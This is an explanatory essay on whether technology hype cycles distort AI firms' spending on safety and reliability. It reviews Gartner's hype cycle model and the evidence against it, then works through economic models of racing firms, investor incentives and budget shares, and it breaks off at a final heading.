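# Do technology hype cycles distort investment in AI safety and reliability?

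## What is a hype cycle, and what would it mean for one to distort spending?

A hype cycle is a pattern in which a new technology raises expectations it cannot yet meet, disappoints people, and then, if it survives, recovers as they learn what it is good for. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology research company Gartner, drew the pattern as a curve in 1995, and Gartner has published charts placing technologies along it ever since. Artificial intelligence has a reputation for fitting the pattern better than most technologies. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) listed it among the "phoenix" technologies, which repeatedly pass through enthusiasm and disillusionment.

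The companies that build AI systems also pay people to find out how often those systems fail and whether they could do serious harm. Money for that work comes out of the same budgets as money for new products, so a boom could shift money from safety work to products, and a bust could cut safety budgets. But a boom can also give a company enough money to hire safety staff it couldn't afford before, and a bust may slow the release of systems that need checking.

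### How Gartner draws the curve

The idea that publicity runs ahead of usefulness predates Fenn. David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of the model, traces it to Howard Fosdick, who published a graph in *Enterprise Systems Journal* in 1992 showing publicity for a technology peaking well before the technology is useful to a company's IT department. Fenn adapted the graph, and Fosdick's phrase "hype phase", for her report *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*. It advised corporate technology buyers not to buy something just because everyone was talking about it, or ignore it once the talk had died down.

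The table lists the curve's five stages by their current names, with Linden and Fenn's account of what investors do at each.

| Stage | What happens to the technology | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | A breakthrough or demonstration gets people talking; usually only prototypes exist | Venture capitalists may fund a few startups |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Press coverage and the number of vendors swell; early products are expensive or awkward, and most companies only watch | Early investors may look to sell |
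| Trough of disillusionment | Trials fail in public, the press turns, vendors merge or fold | Later investors may buy in cheaply |
| Slope of enlightenment | Better products appear, and companies learn where they work | Vendors raise late rounds to pay for marketing and sales |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption begins, at roughly 30 percent of the target audience | Sales to ordinary customers grow |

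The hype cycle's shape comes from adding two simpler curves. Mark Raskino, who wrote Gartner's book on the subject with Fenn, explained them in an interview for The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. One is a wave of social excitement that rises and dies away. The other is the S-curve from studies of innovation, in which a technology improves and spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. Gartner publishes no formula, but the sum can be written as $C(t) = H(t) + S(t)$, where $H(t)$ is the excitement at time $t$ and $S(t)$ is the technology's maturity.

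$C$ falls only while excitement fades faster than maturity grows, that is, while $-H'(t) > S'(t)$, so a technology that matures before the excitement fades may have no trough. Linden and Fenn's examples are text messaging and instant messaging, which companies adopted "without much fanfare". A technology that matures late has a long trough, and one that never matures has no recovery. Raskino said that only about 40 per cent of the innovations Gartner tracks reach the plateau.

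CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* objects that excitement and maturity are different quantities and cannot simply be added without a stated relation between them. Raskino said the vertical axis stands for people's belief in the innovation's "future expected value", which both excitement and working products can support. This reading helps a little, but it makes the curve a picture of opinion, with no unit and no agreed way to measure it.

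In practice, analysts place each technology on the chart by judgement. Linden and Fenn described a consensus assessment, which in the early stages relies more on the level of hype than on the product's apparent maturity. Raskino mentioned stock market activity, media citations and enquiries from clients. *Gartner Releases 2009 Hype Cycle* (Kemsley, 2009), a report on a talk by Fenn, lists the arrival of particular rounds of venture funding among the indicators, alongside the analysts' subjective opinions. Using a technology's position on Gartner's chart to predict investment is therefore partly circular, because the position already reflects some investment.

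Gartner's estimates of how long a technology takes to pass through the cycle also vary a good deal. Linden and Fenn gave five to eight years for a normal technology, two to four for a fast one and up to two decades for a slow one. Raskino said 10 to 30 years, and Gartner now gives three to five as typical. This variation makes the model hard to refute, and whether real technologies follow it is a separate question.

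### Attention, expectations, investment and adoption

People use "hype" to mean at least four things: media coverage of a technology, expectations of it, the money going into it, and the number of people using it. These often rise together, which is why one word seems to be enough, but they may peak at different times.

Gartner originally labelled the vertical axis of its hype cycle chart "visibility", then changed the label to "expectations" in 2009. CIO Wiki reproduces the reasoning: a technology in the trough may still be highly visible because of bad press. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, complained that the model is still inconsistent about which of the two it measures, and that academic work on it mostly tracks forms of visibility such as patents, news coverage and web searches. Such studies can date a peak in attention, but they are much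 weaker evidence of when investors were most optimistic.

Investment follows expectations loosely. A venture fund that raised its money at the peak still has to spend it afterwards, and a company with a half-built data centre will usually finish it. Investors also bet against prevailing expectations. Linden and Fenn thought venture capitalists should ideally invest before the peak, and expected some later-stage investors to buy during the trough, when shares in the surviving companies are cheap. Gartner's current description of the trough is more pessimistic, with investment continuing only if the surviving providers improve their products enough to satisfy early adopters.

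Investment in AI can evidently stay strong while people grow disappointed with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. In Gartner's undated talk *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, the speaker placed generative AI past the peak and on its way into the trough, and thought heavy investment was one reason AI technologies were moving along the curve so fast. The summary of Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the Chinese edition of its chart for AI, describes investment in AI as still strong while attention shifts from generative AI to groundwork such as prepared data and tools for running models in daily use.

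Adoption is the latest of the four, at least in the classic model. Linden and Fenn put the peak of hype at a time when almost nobody has adopted the technology, and adoption at the foot of the slope at often well under 5 percent of the potential market. Shi and Herniman laid the hype curve over the adoption curve and found that its most dramatic parts come before adoption starts. (Gartner has since softened this: its present wording has product usage already increasing at the peak.)

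Of these measures, investment matters most directly for safety spending because it funds salaries and computing power. Attention and expectations matter through their effect on budgets. The choice of measure can also reverse a finding. If news coverage peaks in one year, venture funding peaks two years later, and a company cuts its testing team in between, the cut happened in a bust as measured by news coverage but in a boom as measured by venture funding.

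### Capability, deployment, reliability and safety work

An AI company's spending on its systems falls roughly into four kinds.

Capability work is spending meant to make a system able to do more, for example by training a larger model to write longer programs. Deployment work is spending to put a system into products and serve its users, for example by building a phone app and renting the servers that answer people's questions.

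Reliability work is the testing, monitoring and engineering that make a system do its intended task consistently. For example, a company that sells a customer-service assistant might ask it the same thousand refund questions every night and count how often it describes a refund policy that does not exist. Safety work is research and checking meant to prevent serious harm, including harm to people who are not customers. One example is hiring biologists to test whether a chatbot would give an untrained person real help in making a pathogen.

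The last two differ in who notices a failure, though public discussion often lumps them together. A shop whose chatbot invents a refund policy will hear from angry customers within days and can switch to another provider. Hardly any customer will ever find out whether the same chatbot would have helped a stranger with a pathogen. A boom or a bust could therefore move the two budgets in different directions.

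The boundaries of safety and reliability spending are disputed even for common methods such as training on human feedback, a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher with that second model. The assistant becomes more useful if the raters prefer answers that follow instructions, and safer if they also prefer a refusal when someone asks for help with a crime. The same raters, engineers and computers do both at once, so there is no natural way to divide the cost between usefulness and safety.

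Monitoring is just as hard to classify. A company that logs and scans what its system does can catch a user trying to write malware, or an automated agent about to delete the wrong files. The same logs show how often the service went down and how quickly it replied, which corporate customers want to see before signing a contract. When Gartner's analysts report interest moving toward tools for running models in daily use, some of that is plausibly reliability work, some is deployment and some may be safety, but the share of each can't be determined from the label.

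The definition of safety spending can greatly change the figure. If a company spends $100 million, including $5 million on research that everyone would call safety, $10 million on training on human feedback and $5 million on monitoring, its safety share is 5 percent or 20 percent, depending on what is counted. A company that wants to look responsible has an incentive to count generously, so comparisons between companies are unreliable. Tracking one company over time works better, provided it has not changed what it counts.

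### What would count as distortion

Spending on safety is distorted, in the sense used here, when it differs from what it would have been if expectations about the technology had been accurate. A fall in spending during a bust, or a failure to keep up during a boom, is not by itself a distortion, because budgets should change when the facts change.

Expectations are "accurate" here if they are roughly what a careful person would have formed from the evidence available at the time. If accuracy required perfect foresight, every unlucky bet would count as a distortion. By this definition, a boom need not distort anything. If a technology really is about to become very valuable, investors are right to rush money into it, and a company's safety budget should be whatever suits a very valuable technology. Likewise, a cut to that budget in a bust may be a correction. A company that hired testers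 for twenty products and then sensibly launched five does not need all the testers.

The definition also allows hype to distort safety spending in either direction, because people can misjudge both how useful a system will be and how dangerous it will be. Someone who overrates what a system can do may well overrate the harm it can do, and spend more on safety than someone with accurate expectations would, while someone who overrates how well it works may skip testing it.

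Nobody can observe what a company would have spent if its expectations had been sober, so evidence has to come from comparisons, such as the same company before and after a rush of funding, or similar companies that received more and less of it. Each comparison also involves other differences that could affect spending.

The claim that hype distorts spending is often confused with a separate one. Companies may spend too little on safety at all times, regardless of hype, because other people bear part of the harm when something goes wrong. Even a company with perfect foresight would underspend for that reason.

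The two gaps can offset each other. Suppose a company with accurate expectations would spend $42 million on safety, hype leads it to spend $50 million, and $80 million would be best for society. Hype has distorted the budget by $8 million, and society is better off. So a finding that safety spending is too low is not evidence of a hype effect, and hype can distort safety spending without doing harm.

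### Share, level and timing

Whether a boom is good or bad for safety often depends on what one measures. The safety share is the fraction of a budget spent on safety or reliability work, and the safety level is the absolute amount spent. The example below follows an invented company through one boom and one bust, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| | Total budget | Safety and reliability work | Share |
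|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Boom | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Bust | 400 | 32 | 8% |

In the boom, the company's safety spending rises fivefold while safety's share of spending halves. In the bust, the share recovers even though the company cuts safety spending by more than a third. Someone could therefore truthfully describe safety spending as rising or falling in either period, depending on whether they cite the level or the share.

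Whether the share or the level of safety spending matters more depends on what safety work is needed. If each new capability brings new dangers that need their own tests, safety work has to grow along with capability work, and the share is the better guide. If the work is to solve a research problem that costs about the same whatever the company's size, the level matters more. Both are probably partly true, and it is hard to know how much each applies.

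The remaining measure is timing, which totals can hide. Two companies may spend the same amount and the same share of their budgets on testing over four years, while one tests before it releases a system and the other after the first accidents. Gartner's own account contains hints of the later pattern. Linden and Fenn remarked that a company's ability to deploy a technology may exceed its ability to manage it well. They also described vendors using reports from early customers to improve their products during the trough. Kemsley noted that Fenn used the emergence of best practices as one marker of position along the curve. These remarks suggest that reliability work tends to come after the failures it could have prevented, though they reflect a consultancy's description of technology in general and don't measure anyone's budget. Checking this for a particular AI system would require the dates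 of its tests and release, which a yearly safety budget doesn't include.

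## Do technologies really follow the hype cycle?

To follow the hype cycle, a technology has to rise, fall and recover, in that order. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence of this pattern and found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports.

### Inconsistencies in Gartner's reports

Gartner can't easily dismiss this finding, because the evidence came from its own records. According to deepfreeze9's blog post *Gartner's Hype Cycle as myth* (2021), Dedehayir and Steinert also pointed out that technologies sometimes appear suddenly on the plateau, which becomes clear only when one compares several of Gartner's reports. Gerard noticed that the smartphone similarly appeared on Gartner's slope of enlightenment in 2006, apparently without ever having been at the peak. Perhaps these technologies matured without much attention, or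 perhaps Gartner's analysts overlooked them until they had succeeded. Either way, a company watching the charts would have had no early warning.

Gartner's timetable is also hard to rely on. Linden and Fenn described "long-fuse" technologies, which may have to wait for new infrastructure or regulation. Many of these seemed to them to be perpetually emerging. A buyer who doesn't know in advance that a technology is one of these can't tell whether the wait will be five years or twenty.

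### The search for complete cycles

Other researchers have looked for the cycle in the histories of particular technologies. Researchers interested in hype tend to pick technologies famous for it, which makes rises and falls look more common than they are. But the data may end while a technology is still in its trough, which makes recoveries look rarer than they are.

One study gives the model some support. According to Shi and Herniman, Alkemade and Suurs (2012) analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008. They found signs of hype-cycle dynamics in all three biofuel technologies. Their method has the advantage of tracking what people expected of a technology, while most studies count how often newspapers or patents mention it. But eight years is a short time to see a recovery, and because the three biofuels were all studied in one small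 country, they are closer to a single case than to three separate ones.

Disagreements over whether a technology has completed the cycle are hard to settle, partly because Gartner's curve adds excitement and maturity together, as CIO Wiki complained. This is a bigger problem than it might seem. The invented example below scores excitement $H$ and maturity $S$ separately, and the last three rows add the two scores with different weights on maturity.

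| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement, $H$ | 10 | 100 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Maturity, $S$ | 0 | 5 | 15 | 40 | 60 |
| $H + S$ | 10 | 105 | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| $H + 0.1S$ | 10 | 100.5 | 31.5 | 14 | 11 |
| $H + 10S$ | 10 | 150 | 180 | 410 | 605 |

If excitement and maturity are weighted equally, the curve follows the standard hype cycle. If maturity counts for a tenth as much, the curve rises, falls and never recovers. If maturity counts for ten times as much, the curve never falls. The technology's history is the same in all three cases, and Gartner has never said how to weight maturity against excitement.

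A researcher who counts only news stories leaves out maturity, and will see a recovery only if journalists return to the subject, which they often don't. Linden and Fenn themselves expected coverage to stop once a technology was fully mature, except in a few specialist magazines. So a technology whose news coverage rises and then falls may be an ordinary success that newspapers no longer write about.

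### Twenty years of emerging-technology charts

*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by the venture capitalist Michael Mullany, reviewed every Gartner chart of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle" (quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*). His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well".

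The technologies on Gartner's first chart, from 1995, fared very differently. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising code, became so ordinary that programmers rarely mention it. Emergent computing disappeared from public discussion. Speech recognition looked almost finished but took decades longer to mature. Other technologies kept returning to the charts without getting much closer to maturity. Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017) reproduces Mullany's examples, which include devices that let people control computers by thought, and quantum computing, which was more than a decade away in 2000 and probably still was when he wrote.

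The curve feels familiar even if most technologies don't follow it. Mullany, as Gerard relates, thought this was because people unconsciously misremember their predictions as better than they were, and remember the technologies that succeeded because they still use them. People trying to think of technologies that disappointed will probably remember online shopping, which recovered, but few will remember VoxML, a language for building telephone voice services that Linden and Fenn listed as extinct.

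In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024), The Economist extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies complete the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough do not come back out.

Together, these figures imply that about half of all technologies enter the trough. If four in ten of those that enter it recover, and the ones that recover make up a fifth of all technologies, then the share that enters is $0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5$. Out of every 100 technologies, roughly 50 enter the trough, of which 20 recover and 30 do not. The other 50 avoid it, some by coming into wide use without a crash and some by fading away earlier. This arithmetic is rough and assumes that both estimates refer to the same group of technologies.

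Raskino's figure of 40 percent reaching the plateau does not contradict The Economist's fifth, because it includes technologies that got there without going through a trough. It also covers many more technologies. Gartner published 90 hype cycles, with nearly 2,000 innovation profiles, in the year before Raskino spoke to The Irish Times, while Mullany looked at one chart per year.

### What depends on Gartner's placements

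Mullany and The Economist both took the positions of technologies from Gartner, so their findings depend on how its analysts chart them. Technologies that vanish from one year's chart to the next are the hardest to interpret, because they may have failed or been renamed. Raskino told The Irish Times that technologies are sometimes renamed as they leave the trough, particularly if they came out of the boom with a bad reputation. For example, companies once rented out software over the internet as "application service providers", and the same idea later did well as "software as a service".

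A technology can also merge with others. Linden and Fenn gave the example of machine learning, which in the 1990s combined with regression models from statistics to become data mining. Treating every name that disappears as a failure therefore overstates the number of failures.

Analysts who believe in the curve may also make the opposite error, mistaking a technology that has stopped falling for one that has begun to climb. That would make complete cycles look more common than they are. A technology's position may depend on which chart one reads. Linden and Fenn placed speech recognition on the slope of enlightenment for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers.

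These errors don't necessarily cancel, and nobody has measured either. The one-fifth figure is best read as a summary of how Gartner's analysts repositioned technologies on a chart. Because it comes from Gartner's own data, it is good evidence against Gartner's account, but it is much weaker evidence of the true rate of recovery.

### Internet telephony, gene therapy and superconductors

One way around the problem is to study a technology's history directly. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, did this for three technologies from very different fields because they thought researchers lacked a theory to explain why hype takes different shapes in different settings.

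The first was internet telephony, which carries phone calls as data. A company can try it in one office and keep its old phones everywhere else. Press attention to it went up and down instead of following a single peak and trough. Gartner's account fit the cycle more neatly. *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle* (Fenn, 2002) described it as a "long-time" resident of the trough that was finally moving up the slope as companies put it to use.

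Gene therapy, which treats disease by changing a patient's genes, has much less room for gradual trials of this sort because an early failure can kill someone. In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in an American trial, and his death hurt the reputation of the whole field. High-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier superconductors, caused intense excitement among physicists within months of their discovery in 1986. But they are brittle, and engineers found it hard to turn them into usable wire.

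Van Lente, Spitters and Peine concluded that patterns of hype vary a great deal, and that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. For example, a failed project does less harm if people still believe in the general approach than if the project was their main reason for believing in it. The three technologies they studied cast doubt on the idea that hype has one standard shape, but can't show how common hype is, because they were chosen for having attracted it.

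The 2002 chart poses another difficulty for the model. Fenn reported an unusually large number of technologies in the trough, and attributed this to the many that had entered the market during the investment boom of the late 1990s and then failed to meet expectations. These technologies fell together, after a single boom in the financial markets. Shi and Herniman cite Konrad, who argued in 2006 that expectations can collapse because of financial markets, a competing innovation, or bad results from the technology's own projects.

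A model in which each technology has its own life cycle does not easily account for a crash that hits many technologies at once. Such crashes probably matter most for safety budgets, because a general shortage of money can lead companies to cut good projects along with bad ones. They also make a fall in investment weak evidence that a particular technology has disappointed its users.

### The defence that the curve is only a guide for buyers

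Gartner's defenders could reply that this criticism takes the curve too seriously. Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022) quotes Fenn's later remark that "It was really an observation we were seeing with technology". Linden and Fenn called the hype cycle an educational tool and told companies to use other methods, such as scorecards, to rank technologies against each other. Gartner says clients use the charts to learn about a technology's promise in their own industry. On this view, the curve is a rough generalization that a list of exceptions doesn't refute.

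Gartner hasn't kept to this modest version, however. Linden and Fenn also wrote that most technologies would "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. In its publicity for *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024), Gartner offers clients "an objective map", but in the small print it describes its publications as opinions, not statements of fact. It also concedes there that "some fall off along the way". If The Economist is right, more technologies get stuck in the trough than complete the cycle.

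The exceptions cause trouble for the modest version too. Linden and Fenn named a good many:

| Kind of technology | What happens to it | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-track | Matures without a peak or a trough | Text messaging |
| Phoenix | Goes through enthusiasm and disillusionment again and again | Biometrics |
| Ghost | Works, but stays in the trough for lack of demand | Interactive television |
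| Extinct | Loses to a competitor before reaching the plateau | Analogue high-definition television |
| Embedded | Disappears as a category and survives inside other products | Push technology, which sends users information unasked |

Together, these labels cover almost anything that could happen to a technology. An analyst can always choose the right one afterwards, but a buyer needs to know in advance whether a technology in the trough is a ghost or about to recover, and the curve is the same in both cases.

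Gartner's advice not to buy on excitement alone helps buyers decide whether or not technologies follow the curve. Its advice not to give up on a technology in the trough, however, pays off only if enough technologies recover. Raskino gave The Irish Times the example of food retailers that kept investing in online sales and loyalty cards and did better than those that had not.

Suppose a company sticks with ten technologies in the trough, at a cost of $1 million each, and four recover, as The Economist's estimate would suggest. If each recovery is worth $3 million, the company gains $2 million. If each is worth $2 million, it loses $2 million. Sticking with a technology in the trough can therefore be sensible, but that depends on the size of the gains and on evidence about the particular technology. Gerard complains that Bitcoin promoters instead use the curve itself as evidence, at the moment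 when they have the least proof that their technology will recover.

The people who buy Gartner's charts can influence investment. Gartner's Hung LeHong told WHYY's *Believe the hype* that most buyers of the full report, then priced at $7,500, were entrepreneurs, large companies and perhaps hedge funds. The blogger deepfreeze9 suspects that the curve might therefore be self-fulfilling, if investors who think a technology is entering the trough hold back funding and so deepen it. This is plausible, but deepfreeze9 offers no measurements. If the effect were very strong, technologies would probably follow the curve more closely than they do.

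### What is left of the hype cycle

All these studies have a gap that better data from Gartner would not fill, because Gartner charts only technologies that its analysts have already noticed. According to a summary of Mullany's lessons on a computer networking blog, *Worth Reading* (2020), nobody noticed some major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream, and others made progress while no one was looking. The charts also omit technologies that failed in obscurity. The Economist's fifth is therefore a share of the technologies that attracted attention, and the share of all technologies could be quite different.

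This matters less for AI, because AI is already famous. Among other technologies that became famous, a rise followed by a fall is common enough that a company should plan for it. Dedehayir and Steinert suggested that researchers still look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but within the established models of how technologies develop and spread, and without assuming that one stage must lead to the next.

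Recovery is much less dependable, and it can be hard to say what has recovered. Funding for AI has collapsed and come back more than once. But in 2003 Linden and Fenn counted expert systems, which apply rules written by human specialists, among the AI technologies of the 1980s that had shrunk to niche uses. The later AI boom came mainly from neural networks, which learn from examples. The field recovered without one of its best-known products, so a company that had specialised in expert systems could have waited through the trough for customers who never returned.

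The same caution applies to Gartner's view that generative AI is heading into the trough. If investment does fall, the curve gives companies no good reason to expect it to recover within three to five years, or to return to the same firms and methods. A manager who lays off testers expecting to rehire them in the recovery is relying on the least reliable part of the model.

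## Why might a boom or a bust change what firms spend on safety?

Expectations of a technology can rise and fall whether or not the technology later recovers, and budgets tend to follow them. A manager deciding how much testing to fund weighs the expense and any launch delay against the failures that testing would prevent. A boom makes an early launch look more valuable, but it also gives the firm more money, more users and more to lose if the product fails.

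### The prize for launching first

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson explained why software companies often rush their products out. A program is worth more to each user when many other people use it, the first copy costs far more to make than the rest, and customers who have settled on one product find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant seller, so a company that spends an extra year on security may lose its customers to a faster rival. Under these conditions, Anderson called "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational. He and Tyler Moore later applied this kind of reasoning to dependability in general, and *The Economics of Information Security* mentions finding the best balance between programmers and testers as one of its uses.

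A boom gives companies more reason to hurry if it convinces them, rightly or wrongly, that a market will be huge and that one company will soon dominate it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competing AI teams would cut safety. Each of $n$ teams has a random skill level between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus $s$ finishes first. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth $1-e$, so $e$ measures how much a team minds losing.

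Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth $se$, so the team gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. It also adds $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

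$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

whenever this is below 1. Otherwise the teams choose complete safety. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and five choose 0.2.

A boom that attracts more teams therefore makes all of them less careful. A bigger prize makes teams less careful only if it grows faster than what they stand to lose in a disaster. Suppose the winner earns $W$, and in a disaster every team also loses 100 that it would otherwise keep. Then $e = W/(W+100)$. If $W$ rises from 100 to 400, $e$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and four teams cut their safety from 0.5 to about 0.31. If the 100 also rises to 400, $e$ stays at 0.5 and safety does not change.

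Hype may also matter without changing the prize. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it first. Under some conditions, a race to release is only one of the possible outcomes, and a firm rushes because it expects its rival to rush, which they call a race driven by the fear of missing out. Hype could plausibly shift such a market from waiting to rushing. But they also found conditions in which firms hold back too much, each hoping to learn from the other's mistakes.

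Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to their rivals in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more, but raised that player's chance of a setback at the end. The odds of an unsafe move were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this was significant in only some of the statistical models.

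The researchers had not planned these analyses, and the predictions they had registered in advance failed. For example, players were no more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. The experiment also kept the rewards for speed constant, so it can't show whether bigger rewards make people careless.

### Work that investors can see

A company raising money needs something to show investors, such as an impressive demonstration or a steep rise in users. It is much harder to show them that safety work prevented an accident.

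Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained that if people have limited attention and their employer pays them more for one task, they take attention away from their other tasks. For this reason, critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores argued that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Likewise, a factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces of worse quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for the tasks that compete with it, and that sometimes a fixed wage is best.

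A boom tends to do the opposite, because it offers founders and employees enormous rewards for growth. Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about employers and workers. Applying their result to investors and startups is an inference, but it seems reasonable because a founder also has more tasks than investors can check. Safety work is probably more exposed to this problem than reliability work, because investors can ask how often a service went down last year.

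Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also suggests two remedies. A firm can give the easily measured tasks to some employees and the hard-to-measure ones to others, such as a separate safety team, and pay the second group a steadier wage. This helps keep testers focused on safety but doesn't protect their budget, since whoever divides the money between the teams still has to please investors. When performance is hard to assess, a firm can also use a rule instead of a reward. For example, it might forbid any launch until its testers have signed off.

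### Why a boom could raise safety spending

Much safety work costs money now and prevents losses years later, so whether it gets funded depends on how patient investors are. Suppose a research project costs $5 million and would prevent $10 million of losses five years from now. An investor who wants a 5 percent annual return would fund it, because that benefit is worth about $7.8 million to them today. For an investor who wants 20 percent, the benefit is worth about $4 million, which is less than the project costs.

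Patience can also make rival firms more careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race ahead of what is known about safety or slow down to match it. A disaster would end both firms' profits. Both race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough they restrain themselves without government enforcement, and a lower discount rate makes this restraint easier to sustain. Cheap capital should therefore help, but the investors who supply it aren't always patient. A fund that hopes to sell its stake at the peak of a boom has little reason to care about losses five years away.

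Growth also makes some safety work cheaper per customer. A $2 million set of tests adds 20 cents to the cost of each copy for a firm that sells 10 million, and 2 cents for a firm that sells 100 million. The effect reverses if the boom mostly attracts new competitors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that where safety research is a fixed, upfront cost, more competition means that each firm sells less, earns less back on the research and does less of it.

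*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, adding firms makes each one spend a larger share of its resources on speed. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. If there are few, extra resources may improve safety, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work. So a boom's effect on safety may depend on whether investors back existing firms or new ones.

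Customers may also push firms to spend more on safety as a technology spreads to more serious uses. A company that uses a chatbot to run its payroll won't forgive a wrong answer the way someone trying it for fun will.

Customers can reward dependability only if they can recognise it. Anderson borrowed the economist George Akerlof's example of a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car, so the price falls to $1,000 and only bad cars remain. Rapid change during a boom could make this worse, because buyers have little time to learn which products are dependable.

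### When the money leaves

A bust reduces the pressure to hurry because rivals close or merge and winning looks less valuable. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, going from five teams to two raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.5.

But a bust also leaves less money for safety, and the remaining firms may be desperate. If a startup with six months of cash left rushes out a product that succeeds, it survives. If the product fails badly, the startup closes, as it would have anyway. Trout points out that a firm without enough assets to compensate its victims is "judgment-proof", so the threat of being sued does little to make it careful. A bust could therefore make a rich firm more careful and a poor one less careful, and neither change would show up in an industry average.

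A bust may also make computing power cheaper, if firms that bought too many chips rent them out. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examined what cheaper computing power does to safety. In their model, firms divide it between performance and safety, and safety may become harder to achieve as performance improves. The parameter $\theta$ measures how much harder. If a firm doubles its computing power for both purposes, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

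$$2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how well safety and performance respond to computing power.

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, if a firm doubles its work on both safety and performance, the odds improve by about 19 percent when $\theta$ is 0.5 and worsen by about 16 percent when $\theta$ is 1.5. In the second case, the firm becomes more dangerous because the added performance work outweighs the added safety work. Among identical firms, cheaper computing power improves safety only when $\theta$ is below $\alpha/\beta$. The same condition applies in a boom, when investors' money lets every firm buy more.

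### A worked example

A simple model shows how these pressures affect one firm's budget. The firm spends a share $s$ of its budget on reliability and the rest on making its product more capable. It expects to gain

$$V(1-s) - L e^{-ks}$$

where $V$ is the expected value of launching and $L$ is what the firm loses if the product fails badly. The chance of failure, $e^{-ks}$, depends on the share because new capabilities bring new ways to fail, so reliability work has to keep up with them. The constant $k$ measures how effective that work is.

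Raising $s$ slightly costs the firm $V$ per unit of $s$ and saves it $kLe^{-ks}$. The firm does best where these are equal, which gives

$$s^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{kL}{V}\right)$$

Let $k = 10$ and $L = 100$, and suppose that investors give the firm a budget equal to a tenth of $V$.

| Value of launching, $V$ | Budget | Reliability share | Amount spent on reliability | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
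| 50 | 5 | 30% | 1.5 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 10% |
| 200 | 20 | 16% | 3.2 | 20% |
| 400 | 40 | 9% | 3.7 | 40% |

As the boom grows, the firm spends more than twice as much on reliability, yet its product becomes eight times as likely to fail. Each time $V$ doubles, reliability's share of the budget falls by about 7 percentage points. The amount spent on reliability peaks at about 3.7 when $V$ is around 370, then falls to 1.8 when $V$ is 800 and to zero at 1,000. Read from bottom to top, the table describes a bust, in which the budget shrinks, reliability's share recovers and failures become rarer.

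None of this is a distortion if launching really is worth 400. But suppose it is worth 100 and hype has convinced the firm it is worth 400. The firm then spends 9 percent of its budget on reliability when it should spend 23 percent, which lowers its own expected gain from about 67 to about 51, before counting harm to anyone else.

This result depends on the assumption that the chance of failure is determined by the reliability share. Suppose instead that the chance of failure is $e^{-a}$, where $a$ is the amount spent on reliability. This gives the same answer as before when $V$ is 100. The firm then spends 2.3 at every stage of the boom, so its reliability share falls from 46 percent to 6 percent while the chance of failure stays at 10 percent. This version suits problems that need solving only once.

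### Does the firm's own loss grow with the stakes?

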